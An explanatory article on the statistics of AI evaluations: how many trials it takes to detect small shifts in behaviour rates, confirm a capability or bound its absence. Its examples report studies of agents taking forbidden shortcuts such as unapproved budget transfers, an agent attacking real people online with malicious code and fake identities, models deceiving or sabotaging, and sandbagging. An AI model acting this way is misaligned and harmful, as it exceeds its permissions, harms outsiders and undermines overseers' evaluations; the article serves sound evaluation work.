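# How much data it takes to detect a small change in model behaviour, and how much to confirm that a capability exists

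## What is the difference between finding a behaviour and finding a change in it?

Developers and outside testers learn how an AI model behaves mostly by giving it questions or tasks and grading the results. Sometimes they want to know whether the model does a certain thing at all, such as writing working malware or deceiving a user, and a single run can show that it does. At other times they want to know whether it does that thing more often than it did before someone retrained it or reworded its instructions. Detecting a small change in frequency can take thousands of runs, because a model may respond differently to the same prompt each time.

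### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the pick as a weighted random draw controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce exactly the same output.

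In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Rounding in the arithmetic, differences in hardware and the way servers process many requests together all alter the calculation slightly. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated identical prompts. At temperature zero, the small model gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and llama3.1-8b in about 9%. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run gave a new answer.

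Small differences matter more for agents, which are models that work through many steps using tools such as a command line or an email account. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that repeated runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one pair, run at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. One run then searched for a particular piece of code, while the other looked through the source more widely. The run with the narrower search patched the wrong place and failed the task, and the other succeeded. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out that outside services and the scoring method can also add randomness.

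A *trial* is one run of a model on one prompt or task. A grader (a person, a program or another model) marks each trial as showing the behaviour or not. The result of any one trial is partly luck, and the *rate* is the probability that a trial shows the behaviour.

A rate describes a model together with its sampling settings, a grader and a set of prompts, and it may change if any of these changes. One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues ran solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), where language models ran competing businesses and emailed one another, the main classifier marked 12.58% of the emails as misaligned, while counting every email that any of three AI judges flagged gave 16.57%.

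The choice of prompts is easy to overlook. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population that nobody sees in full. The *prompt distribution* is that population together with the weight of each kind of prompt in it, and the test score estimates the average over this distribution. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, warn that a single summary rate is sensitive to the mix of situations in a benchmark. Testers must also choose a *sampling depth*, the number of trials they run on each prompt. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each task ten times for each configuration, and they say that most papers on such agents report only one run per task.

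### An agent in an office

Suppose a company tests an AI agent on ordinary office tasks, with a simulated inbox, calendar and budget system. In 10% of trials, the agent takes an unauthorised action, such as moving money out of another team's budget without approval from finance. The company then changes the agent's instructions, perhaps by adding a line stressing deadlines, and the rate rises to 12%.

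The new wording is the *intervention*, and 10% is the *baseline rate*. The trials with the old wording form one *arm* of the experiment, and the trials with the new wording form the other. The *shift* is the difference between the two rates, here 2 percentage points. Somebody else at the company has a separate question, which is whether this agent can rebuild a corrupted set of accounts from partial backups, a job hard enough that nobody knows the answer.

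The figures are hypothetical, but researchers run tests much like this one. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven simulated work tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. One shortcut was the budget transfer described above. The models took the shortcut, which most versions of the tasks forbade, in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1%). Three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9% of those cases, so a different choice of tasks could have produced a very different rate.

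### The two claims

A trial succeeds if the model shows the behaviour or completes the task, and a *presence claim* is the claim that some trial succeeds. If the *elicitation probability* p(x) is the success rate on one fixed prompt x, the presence claim is that p(x) is greater than zero for at least one prompt. One success proves it, provided the grader scored that trial correctly.

A *shift claim* compares the average of p(x) over the same distribution of prompts without the intervention (R₀) and with it (R₁). The claim is that R₁ − R₀ is not zero or, more ambitiously, that it has a certain size. In the office example, R₁ − R₀ = 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02.

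The old and new instructions need to be tested on the same distribution of jobs because the mix affects the measured rate. Suppose the office agent takes unauthorised actions in 18% of budgeting jobs and 2% of scheduling jobs. A test with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 10%, while a test with five eighths budgeting jobs gives 12%. Testing the old instructions on the even mix and the new ones on the uneven mix would therefore show a 2-point rise even if the agent's behaviour hadn't changed.

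Testers can show that a behaviour exists without knowing how often it occurs, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did in 2026. It ran a set of hacking exercises 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", but could not yet say how likely it was elsewhere. The fraction 10 in 122 is a poor guide to that likelihood because it pools seven models, one of which, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions.

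*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compares rates across eight models in the same 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of trials, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The comparisons use one set of prompts, as a claim about a shift requires, but they are between models and involve no intervention. The gap between 60% and 32% is hard to attribute to chance, but in a test with a few hundred trials, chance alone often produces gaps like the one between 8% and 7%.

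One successful trial is enough to show that a model is capable of a behaviour, however many other trials fail. Showing that the behaviour has changed requires comparing two averages, each of which varies by chance. This variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as much data.

Large changes can therefore be detected without thousands of trials. Järviniemi and colleagues also resumed Mythos 5's original run from an edited summary of its progress. With 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise, the model went on attacking in every trial they observed. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that blocking the official procedure raised the use of shortcuts by 15.7 points. Each version of their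 tasks got 210 trials, so the rise amounted to about 33 extra cases, whereas a rise of 2 points would have amounted to about four.

### Capability and propensity

The two questions about the office agent also differ because rebuilding the accounts is a matter of *capability*, while taking unauthorised actions is a matter of *propensity*. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do.

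Presence claims and shift claims can each be about a capability or a propensity. The most common combinations are presence claims about capabilities and shift claims about propensities.

| | Presence claim | Shift claim |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent rebuilds the corrupted accounts in at least one trial. | A new version of the agent completes 33% of difficult jobs, where the old one completed 31%. |
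| Propensity | The agent takes an unauthorised action in at least one trial, although a permitted route was open. | Unauthorised actions rise from 10% to 12% of trials after the instructions change. |

How much one success proves about a capability depends on how "capability" is defined. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". One success doesn't establish that reliability. In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, a coding agent solved 52.9% of its tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. For many safety questions, what matters is whether a system can succeed at all, since an attacker who can retry needs only one success. A company that wants its accounts rebuilt every month needs reliable success, so it needs to know the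 success rate.

People also confuse capability with propensity when a model looks well behaved. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents that operate smartphones, at moments when the next tap could do harm. One agent, AutoGLM 9B, chose the unsafe action only 9.5% of the time, among the lowest rates in the study, but it chose the safe action only 19.0% of the time. In the remaining 71.5% of cases it did nothing useful, tapping elsewhere or leaving the page. A low rate of unauthorised actions in the office could likewise mean that the agent respects the rules or that it cannot work the budget system. If it cannot, a more capable version may behave worse with no change in its inclinations.

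Propensity is harder to test than capability. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* points out that capability tests measure what a model can do, whereas alignment tests have to establish whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. Testers can tell a model to try its hardest at rebuilding accounts, but if they tell it to misbehave, the result doesn't show its own tendency. AISI looked for sabotage by three Claude models working as simulated research assistants in an AI company, and found none. It noted that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, which its method might not catch.

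### False alarms, misses and the size of a test

Suppose the company runs 1,000 trials in each arm, every one on a different prompt. Even if the new instructions change nothing and both rates are 10%, the two counts will rarely match. Counts of 95 and 108 would be unremarkable. The usual rule is to take a gap seriously only if chance alone would produce one at least that large in at most 5% of experiments. With these numbers, the gap must be at least about 2.6 percentage points.

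A *false alarm* means concluding that a behaviour or shift is there when it is not. For example, the new wording might make no difference, but the arms happen to come out at 9% and 12%, so the company withdraws a harmless instruction. Under the usual rule, this happens in about one in twenty experiments where there is no real difference.

A *miss* is the failure to find a behaviour or shift that exists. For example, the rate has risen to 12%, but the arms come out at 10.5% and 11.5%, and the company sees nothing worth acting on. *Power* is the probability that a test finds a shift of a stated size when it exists, which is one minus the probability of a miss. The office experiment has a power of only about one third, so the company would miss the rise in about two experiments out of three.

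Tests for whether a behaviour exists can also produce false alarms and misses, but for different reasons than tests for a change. A false alarm usually comes from a grading mistake, such as marking a transfer as unauthorised when finance had approved it by telephone. A miss comes from stopping too early, because an agent that can rebuild the accounts once in fifty attempts will probably fail the first ten.

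A *confidence interval* is the range of values reasonably consistent with the data. Miller calculates it from the standard error, which measures how far an average would typically stray if one repeated the test. For yes-or-no grades, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate and n the number of independent trials. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and over many experiments about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value. To get the standard error of the difference between two separate arms, one squares their standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. If the office arms come out at exactly 10% and 12%, their standard errors are 0.95 and 1.03 points, which combine to 1.40. The interval for the shift then runs from −0.7 to +4.7 points, which includes both no change and a 4-point rise, twice the real one.

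The recipe assumes that trials are independent, and they often are not. The 12.58% rate in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* came from 2,583 emails and had a 95% interval of 8.88% to 16.61%. That is about three times as wide as the formula gives for 2,583 independent trials, as one would expect if emails from the same simulated business resemble one another. The interval is too wide to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 12%. But misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulations, so there is little doubt that they occur, even though the researchers checked the classifier against only 50 emails labelled by one person.

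The *minimum detectable shift* is the smallest shift that an experimental design can detect with a stated power, usually 80%. For the office experiment it is about 4 points, so with 1,000 trials in each arm the company could reliably detect a rise from 10% to 14%, but not the rise to 12%. Detecting a 2-point shift would take nearly 4,000 trials in each arm. Similarly, Bjarnason and colleagues found that ten runs of a 500-task coding benchmark, or 5,000 trials for each agent, can reliably detect only improvements of 2 points or more. They conclude that a reported gain from 31% to 33%, based on one run of each agent, could be due to chance.

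## How many attempts does it take to show that a capability exists?

The company with the office agent can stop testing as soon as the agent rebuilds the corrupted accounts once. The number of attempts the company should plan for depends on how often the agent succeeds, which nobody knows beforehand.

### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so if the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

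1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the agent rebuilds the accounts once in fifty attempts on average, p is 0.02. Ten attempts give only an 18% chance of at least one success. Fifty attempts produce one success on average, but the chance of at least one is only 64%, because some batches of fifty contain several successes and others contain none.

To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the company needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p. For the agent that succeeds once in fifty attempts, the exact formula gives 149 attempts and the approximation gives 150.

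| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance of a success | 80% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 7 | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 35 | 80 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 69 | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If a model succeeds at a task a tenth as often, it takes about ten times as many attempts to see a success, so a fixed budget can be ample for one task and far too small for another. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) presents a method that uses more than 110 model calls on each hard maths problem, and calculates how often 110 plain attempts would solve a problem if a perfect checker picked out any correct answer. The chance is 99.6% for a problem with a 5% success rate per attempt, 66.9% at a 1% rate, and 10.4% at a 0.1% rate. Without knowing the per-attempt rates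 for the problems tested, one can't tell how much of the method's success simple repetition would have matched.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. If the office agent leaves half-repaired files behind, its next attempt is a different task. To prevent this, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) reset all the records before each attempt in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, which tested agents on 507 simulated business jobs, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims.

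Their results also show why the average rate on a benchmark is a poor substitute for p. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts overall, but it solved 10.93% of the jobs in all 20 attempts and 10.65% in none. If every job had a 51.7% success rate, almost no jobs would have fallen into either group. More retries might solve some of the unsolved jobs, but *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out that a set of tasks may include some with a success rate of zero, where retrying is useless.

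### Searching for an approach that works

A presence claim requires only that some attempt works, so evaluators can reword the prompt, add tools, allow more time or train the model further between attempts, and keep the best result. This is called *elicitation*. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that finding dangerous capabilities requires testing models at the upper limit of their abilities.

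When attempts have different success rates, the chance that they all fail is the product of their chances of failure, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). One good approach can make this product small. Suppose the company's first wording of the accounts task succeeds in 0.1% of attempts. Three hundred attempts with that wording have a 26% chance of producing at least one success. Now suppose the company divides the 300 attempts equally among ten wordings, one of which succeeds 10% of the time and the other nine 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one success is then 97%.

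The case for search is even stronger when a model performs below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To study it, they often train a model to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. Thousands of attempts without the password might reveal little of the model's ability. But according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), further training on a small number of correct demonstrations recovers the hidden capability.

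The extra training may have taught the model something new. This is unlikely if a few dozen demonstrations restore good answers across a whole subject, but more likely if the evaluators used thousands of examples of the same task they then tested. Either way, the success shows what the retrained model can do, which matters if users or attackers could retrain it too.

### Why the same freedom biases a comparison

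Suppose the company writes ten new versions of the agent's instructions and runs 1,000 trials of each. None of them has any effect, so the true rate of unauthorised actions is 10% for every version. By luck, the version with the highest measured rate will show about 11.5% on average. If the company reports only that version, it will seem to have found a rise of 1.5 percentage points.

It might also announce a false discovery. If it tests each of the ten versions against a separate baseline arm, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. This is the same formula as for at least one success, with false alarms in place of successes. But extra comparisons will sooner or later produce a "significant" difference even if nothing has changed, while extra attempts at rebuilding the accounts can produce a genuine success only if the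 agent is capable of one.

Statisticians call the inflation of the best-looking result the *winner's curse*. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark on which 173 models had attempted the same 500 tasks. The two leaders tied at 79.2%, which the researchers estimated was about 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

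Searching over prompts has a similar effect. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for better prompts for eleven models on maths questions, using four different search budgets. The best-looking prompt scored an average of 3.06 points above a reference score for the whole shortlist of candidates, partly because the reference also gives weight to weaker prompts. The best-looking prompt's score correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 21 of the 44 cases, which is no better than chance.

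With enough freedom in designing and analysing an experiment, a researcher can find almost any effect. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) looked for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it, in 2,430 versions of one experiment on language models. The versions differed in choices such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Vaccaro recommends that researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data.

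The company can still use a pilot study to find the wording with the largest effect, but it should then measure that effect in new trials of both that wording and the old instructions. It should also run new trials of its best prompt for the accounts task if it wants to know how often that prompt works, because the trials used to choose the prompt probably overstate its success rate.

### What one success leaves unknown

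Suppose the agent rebuilds the accounts once in 100 attempts. The observed rate is 1%, but the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives −1% to 3%, and a rate can't be negative. The formula works badly when there are only a few successes, so an exact calculation is better.

The lower end of the exact interval is the rate at which 100 attempts would produce at least one success only 2.5% of the time. Setting 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ equal to 0.025 gives a p of about 0.025%, or one success in about 4,000 attempts. The upper end is the rate at which 100 attempts would produce at most one success only 2.5% of the time, which is about 5.4%, or one success in about 18 attempts. The company knows that the agent can do the job but has little idea how often it will succeed.

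The interval also depends on when the company planned to stop testing. If it had planned to stop at the first success, and that success came on the 100th attempt, the upper end would be 3.7%. If it made only one attempt and that attempt succeeded, the result is compatible with any success rate above 2.5%.

A model with a high success rate can still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single attempt, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The study also measured how many families each model got right every time. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest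 Questions*, this meant 16 correct answers out of 16, from four attempts at each variant. By that standard, the best five models averaged 85.8%, and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success per family was enough, all five scored 100%.

If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families. The actual figure was 86%, which suggests that the errors cluster, with the models almost always right on most families and often wrong on a few. The study probably exaggerates how unreliable models are on everyday questions, because each family is built around a question that at least one of five earlier models got wrong.

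The gap is wider on longer jobs. In Li and colleagues' business tests, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts but completed only 47.5% of the jobs on all 20 attempts. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 51.7% and 10.9%.

### When a model can succeed by luck

One success is enough to show that a model can rebuild a set of accounts, because that doesn't happen by accident. But a model that knows nothing has a 25% chance of picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question with four options, so one correct answer doesn't show that it knows the answer. If it guesses afresh each time, it has a 96% chance of being right at least once in 11 attempts.

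To test whether a model's success rate is above 25%, evaluators need many different questions on the same subject, with the correct answers spread evenly over the four positions. Repeating the same question isn't enough, because a model without the relevant knowledge may still favour one option and will score 100% if that option is right.

On 20 such questions, a model that guesses gets 5 right on average. It gets 8 or more right about 10% of the time, and 9 or more about 4% of the time. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%, the evaluators should claim that the model is doing better than guessing only if it gets at least 9 right.

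That test will miss a modest amount of knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answers to 10% of the questions and guesses the rest. Its success rate r is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25, or 32.5%. The number of questions needed to find the difference from 25% with a power of 80% is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(r(1 − r))) / (r − 0.25)]²

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 to 80% power. For this model, n is about 220 questions. If guessing were impossible, 16 questions would give the same 80% chance of finding the knowledge, because a single correct answer would be enough to show it.

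If a model knows only 1% of the answers, evaluators need about 161 questions to show that it knows any when lucky guesses are impossible, and about 20,700 when they are possible. If the model knows a tenth as many answers, they need ten times as many questions without guessing and nearly a hundred times as many with it. When luck can produce successes, evaluators must distinguish a small excess of successes from random variation, as they must when detecting a small change in behaviour. A grader that sometimes passes failed work creates the same difficulty.

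Trying several prompts also becomes misleading when the model can guess correctly. If the evaluators try ten prompts on the 20 questions, and the model guesses anew for each prompt, there is a 34% chance that at least one prompt will reach 9 correct answers. They would need to retest the best-scoring prompt on new questions.

A better remedy is to ask questions that are hard to guess. If a question asks for a three-digit code and every code is equally likely, a guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, so a model that answers correctly the first time almost certainly didn't guess. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score automatically, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen note in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, but they are easier to guess.

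## How many failed attempts justify saying that a capability is absent?

No run of failures can prove that a capability is absent. If the office agent fails to rebuild the accounts 50 times in a row, it may be unable to do the job, or it may succeed once in a thousand attempts. An agent with that success rate would fail all 50 attempts 95% of the time. The failures are evidence against higher success rates, since an agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts would fail all 50 in only about one in 200 such tests.

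*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a success as a lower bound on capability, because the system can do at least that much. A run of failures gives an upper bound only on the success rate under the conditions tested.

### The highest rate that fits the results

The usual convention is to rule out any success rate p at which the chance of n straight failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, is below 5%. The highest rate left, U, solves (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so

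U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 failures, U is 5.8%. A 95% chance of at least one success takes roughly 3/p attempts, so after n attempts that all fail, U is about 3/n, or 6% for 50 failures. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 JAMA article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

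For several test sizes, the table gives the bound and the chance that a model with a given true success rate would fail every attempt.

| Trials, none successful | 95% upper bound | Chance of this result at a true rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 60.5% | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
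| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% |

Evaluators need 2,995 trials without a success to bring the bound below 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives this number for software that flags AI-written text, where the trials are human-written documents and a "success" is a false alert.

The 95% means that, over many tests, the method gives a bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. This is different from the probability that this agent's rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the evaluators knew beforehand. Suppose nine of ten models succeed at a task in 1% of attempts and the tenth can't do it at all. Evaluators pick one at random, and it fails 300 times. The bound is just under 1%, yet there is still a 31% chance that they picked one of the nine, whose true rate is above the bound.

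### Rates too low to test

Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many trials. In 1993, civil aviation aimed for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded that year that testing cannot establish such low rates for safety-critical software, and that engineers need other kinds of evidence, such as knowledge of how the software works.

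The same limit applies to AI models, which can handle so many requests that very low rates matter. A model that answers ten million requests a day and misbehaves in 0.001% of them does so 100 times a day. Lowering the bound to 0.001% would take about 300,000 trials with no misbehaviour.

### Testing against a threshold

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats the problem as a test against a threshold. Evaluators choose a success rate p₀ at which the capability would matter. They then assume that the model's true rate is p₀ or higher and check whether the results contradict this. If k of n trials succeed, they calculate the probability of k or fewer successes at a rate of exactly p₀. If this probability, the *p-value*, is 5% or less, they conclude that the true rate is below p₀.

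With no successes in n trials, the p-value is (1 − p₀)ⁿ, so a threshold of p₀ = 1% takes 299 trials. One success in 473 trials, or two in 628, would support the same conclusion. But if the model has succeeded even once, "absent" can only mean "rarer than the threshold".

The threshold test assumes that the model's success rate is at least the threshold until the data show otherwise, whereas a test for a change assumes that there is no difference. A small experiment on a change will often find nothing, which may look reassuring, but a small evaluation can't show that the success rate is below the threshold. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the p-value for a 1% threshold is 37%, so the evaluators must leave the question open.

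Some models with success rates well below the threshold also fail the test. A model that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials, and so of failing a test that allows no successes. If the evaluators plan 473 trials and allow one success, its chance of failing falls to 8%.

The choice of p₀ depends partly on how many attempts someone could make in real use. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their test to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the policy claims that accompanied them. They do not name the evaluations in their abstract.

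### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Evaluators can check the evidence after every trial instead of fixing the number of trials in advance. They can do this with the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised for quality control in the 1940s. For the office agent, it could work as follows.

1. The company chooses a rate it considers too high, say 1%, and one it would accept, say 0.1%.
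2. It chooses the error rates it will tolerate. Let α be the chance of clearing an agent whose rate is 1%, and β the chance of rejecting one whose rate is 0.1%. Here both are 5%.
3. It keeps a running ratio, R, of how probable the results so far would be at 0.1% to how probable they would be at 1%. R starts at 1. Each failed attempt multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.
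4. It stops and clears the agent if R reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 19. It stops and rejects the agent if R falls to β/(1 − α), which is 1/19. Otherwise it runs another trial.

An agent that never succeeds passes after 326 trials. A single success cancels the evidence from about 254 failures, so an agent with one success passes after 581 trials. Two successes in the first 185 trials end the test with a rejection. R can overshoot a limit, so the actual error rates differ slightly from the chosen ones.

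A fixed-length test with the same two targets needs 628 trials and allows two successes. If the agent's true success rate is 0.1%, the sequential test takes about 415 trials on average, a third fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

No stopping rule can clear an agent at the 1% threshold after fewer than 299 straight failures, because an agent that succeeds 1% of the time would fail that many times in a row more than 5% of the time. An agent that never succeeds would therefore pass a fixed test of 299 trials sooner than this sequential one. The sequential test saves trials only when compared with a fixed test that tolerates occasional successes equally well.

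The company has to choose its stopping rule before it starts. Suppose it plans 299 trials but, whenever a success appears, blames a faulty set-up and starts again. Eventually it will get 299 failures in a row and report no successes in 299 trials. If the agent's true success rate is 1%, this takes about 1,900 trials on average.

### Testing several capabilities

An evaluator who tests ten capabilities has ten chances to wrongly conclude that one is absent, just as a company that tests ten versions of its instructions has ten chances of a false alarm. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe two corrections for this, named after the statisticians Bonferroni and Simes.

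Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, so each of the ten needs a p-value of 0.5% or less. For a 1% threshold and no successes, this raises the number of trials per capability from 299 to 528. Methods based on Simes's work are less strict. A common one clears all ten capabilities if the highest p-value is 5% or less. Otherwise, it clears the remaining nine if the next highest is 2.5% or less, then the remaining eight if the one after that is 1.67% or less, and so on. This method is valid if the results are independent, and under some kinds of positive correlation.

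A company that will release its model only if all ten capabilities pass doesn't need to correct for running ten tests. It can wrongly release the model only if a capability above the threshold passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

### How far a clean result should change an opinion

Passing a test doesn't show how strongly the results favour one rate over another. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the probability of the results under one hypothesis by their probability under another. Kaur calculates it for benchmarks of harmful requests. Kaur works at the research arm of a security company, and such companies may gain if developers buy more outside testing, but the main calculations are correct and easy to repeat.

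Suppose a model produces harmful outputs at a rate of either 0.1% or 0.05%. A benchmark of 520 prompts would find no harmful outputs 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one. If it finds none, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77, so somebody who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44%. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same result has a ratio of 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%.

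A benchmark with no successes needs 458 prompts to divide the odds of the higher rate by ten when that rate is 1%, and 4,602 when it is 0.1%. Kaur also calculates that if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 independent prompts with no successes would not halve its odds.

These figures depend partly on comparing each rate with half of it, which is a small difference. If a 0.1% rate is compared with never producing harmful outputs, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77.

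Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful output. At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful outputs, and at 0.5%, two or three. Seeing only one therefore favours the lower rate, though less strongly than seeing none. Between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful output multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by only 1.30. With 520 prompts, the two results carry equal weight when the higher rate is about 0.133% and the lower rate is half that. Below 0.133%, the single harmful output is the stronger evidence. With ten times as many prompts, this threshold is a tenth as high.

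Kaur then applied the calculations to eight widely used test suites. *False certification* here means the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful outputs on a suite. At a harm rate of 0.1%, this chance is 73.1% for StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 59.4% for AdvBench, which has 520, and 12.2% for the largest suite, a set of 2,100 questions from SafetyBench. At a harm rate of 1%, it is below 5% for seven of the eight suites.

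The audit depends only on the number of prompts in each suite and on assumed harm rates. The suites include XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. The audit's percentages therefore describe what tests of these sizes could show about rare harms, whatever the suites were built to measure. Finding no harmful outputs is misleading only if somebody claims too much from it. A developer who got no harmful outputs from AdvBench and reported an upper bound of 0.57% would be correct, even if the true rate were 0.1%.

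### When the bound is too low

All these calculations assume independent trials. Suppose a model misbehaves every time on 5% of prompts and never on the others. Testers choose 20 prompts at random and run each one 50 times. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 prompts triggers the behaviour. The testers would then report zero cases in 1,000 trials and an upper bound of 0.3%, when the true rate is 5%.

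Very similar prompts cause a milder form of the same problem. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, which roughly doubles the upper bound, to 1.1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation statistically to get a formal bound.

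The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts tested. Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from users of a chatbot site. By two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. But those queries represent ordinary use, and an attacker's prompts might be much closer to the benchmarks.

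Evaluators often divide a long task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position at each one, so that failing one milestone doesn't prevent testing on the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails all ten runs at each of four milestones. An agent with a success rate of about 9% at every milestone would fail all 40 runs 2.5% of the time, and would pass all four milestones in a row about six times in 100,000.

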